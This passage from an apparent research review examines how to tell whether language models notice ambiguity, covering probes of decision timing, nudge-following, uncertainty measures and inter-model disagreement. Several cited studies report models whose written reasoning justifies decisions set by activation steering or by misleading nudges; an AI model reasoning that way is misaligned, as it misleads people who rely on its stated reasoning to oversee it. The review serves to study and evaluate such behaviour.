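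This measure can only be applied after the model has answered, because the researchers need the final answer to find the commitment point. It also ignores any answer left out of the comparison. If a model gives "cannot tell" a probability of 90%, "yes" 9% and "no" 1%, then δ, comparing only "yes" and "no", is log 9, or about 2.2, which looks like a firm "yes". Zhang and colleagues' general definition allows more than two answers, and a closure test would have to include "cannot tell" as one of them.

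A model sometimes commits to a decision only late in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier that saw just the input text (0.664 against 0.631, where 0.5 is chance). The decision became easy to predict only near the end of the reasoning, whereas information about what was missing or unclear was strongest before the reasoning began. A model may therefore detect that something is missing or unclear before it decides what to do about it.

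Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the reverse for decisions about whether to use a tool such as a search engine. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the model's activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision, so someone reading only that reasoning would think it had led to the choice.

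### Whether this applies to moral questions

Gai et al., Boppana et al. and Zhang et al. all used tasks with correct answers. Nobody has shown that models commit to an answer in the same way on moral or interpersonal questions, and there are reasons to expect differences.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested models with misleading nudges, such as a claim that an authority or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, in about 35% of the reasoning it classified, the model reached the correct conclusion but then gave the answer the nudge suggested. On moral questions the figure was 16%, and in 82% of cases the nudge had become part of the argument. A contradiction between reasoning and answer is therefore a useful warning sign on factual questions, but moral reasoning can look consistent even when a nudge has determined its conclusion.

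*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers similar evidence. Across six moral dilemmas, models' choices depended mainly on the dilemma, not on how sophisticated their stated reasons were. This is consistent with models committing to an answer early, but it would also happen if they had learned one style of moral argument and used it for everything.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people read the reasoning of models whose moral verdicts remained unstable even when they reasoned before answering. The readers looked for places where a model checked its conclusion against the facts, reconsidered a first leaning or examined another interpretation. They also judged whether each check could have changed the verdict or was only a surface hedge. Two raters agreed well on both points (kappa of 0.90 and 0.77). Such coding works on questions with no correct answer, but it can't show whether a check that looks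 serious had any effect.

An evaluator could combine the cutting method with a choice of answers, stopping the model's reasoning about the employee at several points and each time offering "about her", "not about her" and "the message does not settle it". The evaluator would then repeat the test on the clear twin, in which the supervisor explains that the report was late. Early commitment is fine on the twin, because the message contains the answer. If the model chooses "about her" just as early when nobody has given a reason, it is probably not weighing the alternatives in the reasoning that follows. The interruption itself could provoke a verdict, so the evaluator should also check that the model chooses "the message does not settle it" reasonably often on questions where that answer is plainly right.

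### Why varied answers do not show that a model noticed

An easier approach would be to ask the same question many times and treat varied answers as a sign that the model detected the ambiguity, or to use the probability the model assigns to its own words. Both can work reasonably well as measures of uncertainty on questions with one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* why they fail on questions without a single right answer.

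They separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the question, and is the spread of the true answers. Epistemic uncertainty belongs to the model, and is the distance between its answers and the true spread. With *P* for the true shares and *Q* for the model's, the two add up to the cross-entropy introduced earlier:

−Σ *P* log₂ *Q* = −Σ *P* log₂ *P* + Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answers (aleatoric), and the second is the model's error (epistemic). When only one answer is right, the first term is zero and the error is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its answers then gives the right one a probability below 1, so a wide spread reliably indicates error. When several answers are valid, a wide spread is no longer a reliable sign of error.

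| Model's answers | True shares | Spread of the model's answers (bits) | Model's error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 100/0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 99/1 | 67/33 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

The first two models give identical answers, but one is ignorant and the other is perfect. The last model looks almost certain but has the largest error. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's distribution of answers can reliably distinguish such cases.

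They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. One measure was based on how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For the base version of Gemma, it ranked pairs of questions correctly by the size of the model's error 91% of the time when each question had one answer. That fell to 55% and 66% on two datasets with multiple answers, where guessing would give 50%. A measure based on the probability of the answer's wording fell from 79% to 53% and 64%. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures tended to rank questions with larger errors below those with smaller ones.

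The true shares in this experiment are debatable. Tomov and colleagues estimated them from how often Wikipedia supports each answer, which gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33% for "one princess in Frozen". Both answers are true at once, so the question is not ambiguous under the rule Lee and colleagues propose. It is also unclear whether a model should name Anna a third of the time. But the proof does not depend on these estimates, and it applies equally to questions on which people's values differ.

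The last row of the table is the most worrying for a closure test. A model that tells the employee 99 times in 100 that her work is to blame will look confident by any measure of spread, and that number doesn't show whether the model ever noticed another possible cause. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) explores a possible fix that uses differences in activations between ambiguous and clear sentences. *Uncovering Confident Failures* instead adds a measure of disagreement between models of similar size, which can expose a model that repeats the same wrong answer. But Tomov and colleagues found that disagreement among their three models also failed to track error on questions with several answers.

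### When models confidently contradict each other

An evaluator can still detect premature closure by looking for models that give decisive answers in opposite directions. If two models receive the same message and each rules out the other's answer, at least one of them does so without justification.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) sort rules into those that a fixed procedure can check, such as keeping logs for 24 months, and those that need judgement, such as making an "adequate" disclosure. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. They often contradicted one another on 231 requirements from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, where kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 and at least one model dissented on 61% of the requirements.

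The study shows that the models disagreed, but not that they were confident, because the instructions forbade hedging. Rhodes argues that the models' disagreement isn't appropriate humility, since humble models would hedge instead of giving firm, opposite labels. But a model that considered a rule borderline still had to pick a side, just as annotators do when they have no "cannot tell" option.

GPT-4o classified 41 requirements as checkable and Llama classified 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The two models seem to have ranked the requirements similarly but used different cutoffs, as people do with vague words such as "tall".

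A better version would use questions that annotators have already found ambiguous and would let every model answer "the message does not settle it". Suppose one model then tells the employee in 19 of 20 fresh conversations that the coldness is about her, and another tells her in 18 of 20 that it is not. The format did not force either model to choose, and the annotators found that the message supports neither verdict, so both models have closed prematurely.

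Agreement between models proves much less than disagreement does, because models learn from similar text and can share a mistake. The four models in Rhodes's study disagreed on only a third of 73 rules for an AI system that handles credit, but all of them tended to treat matters of judgement as things a fixed procedure could check.
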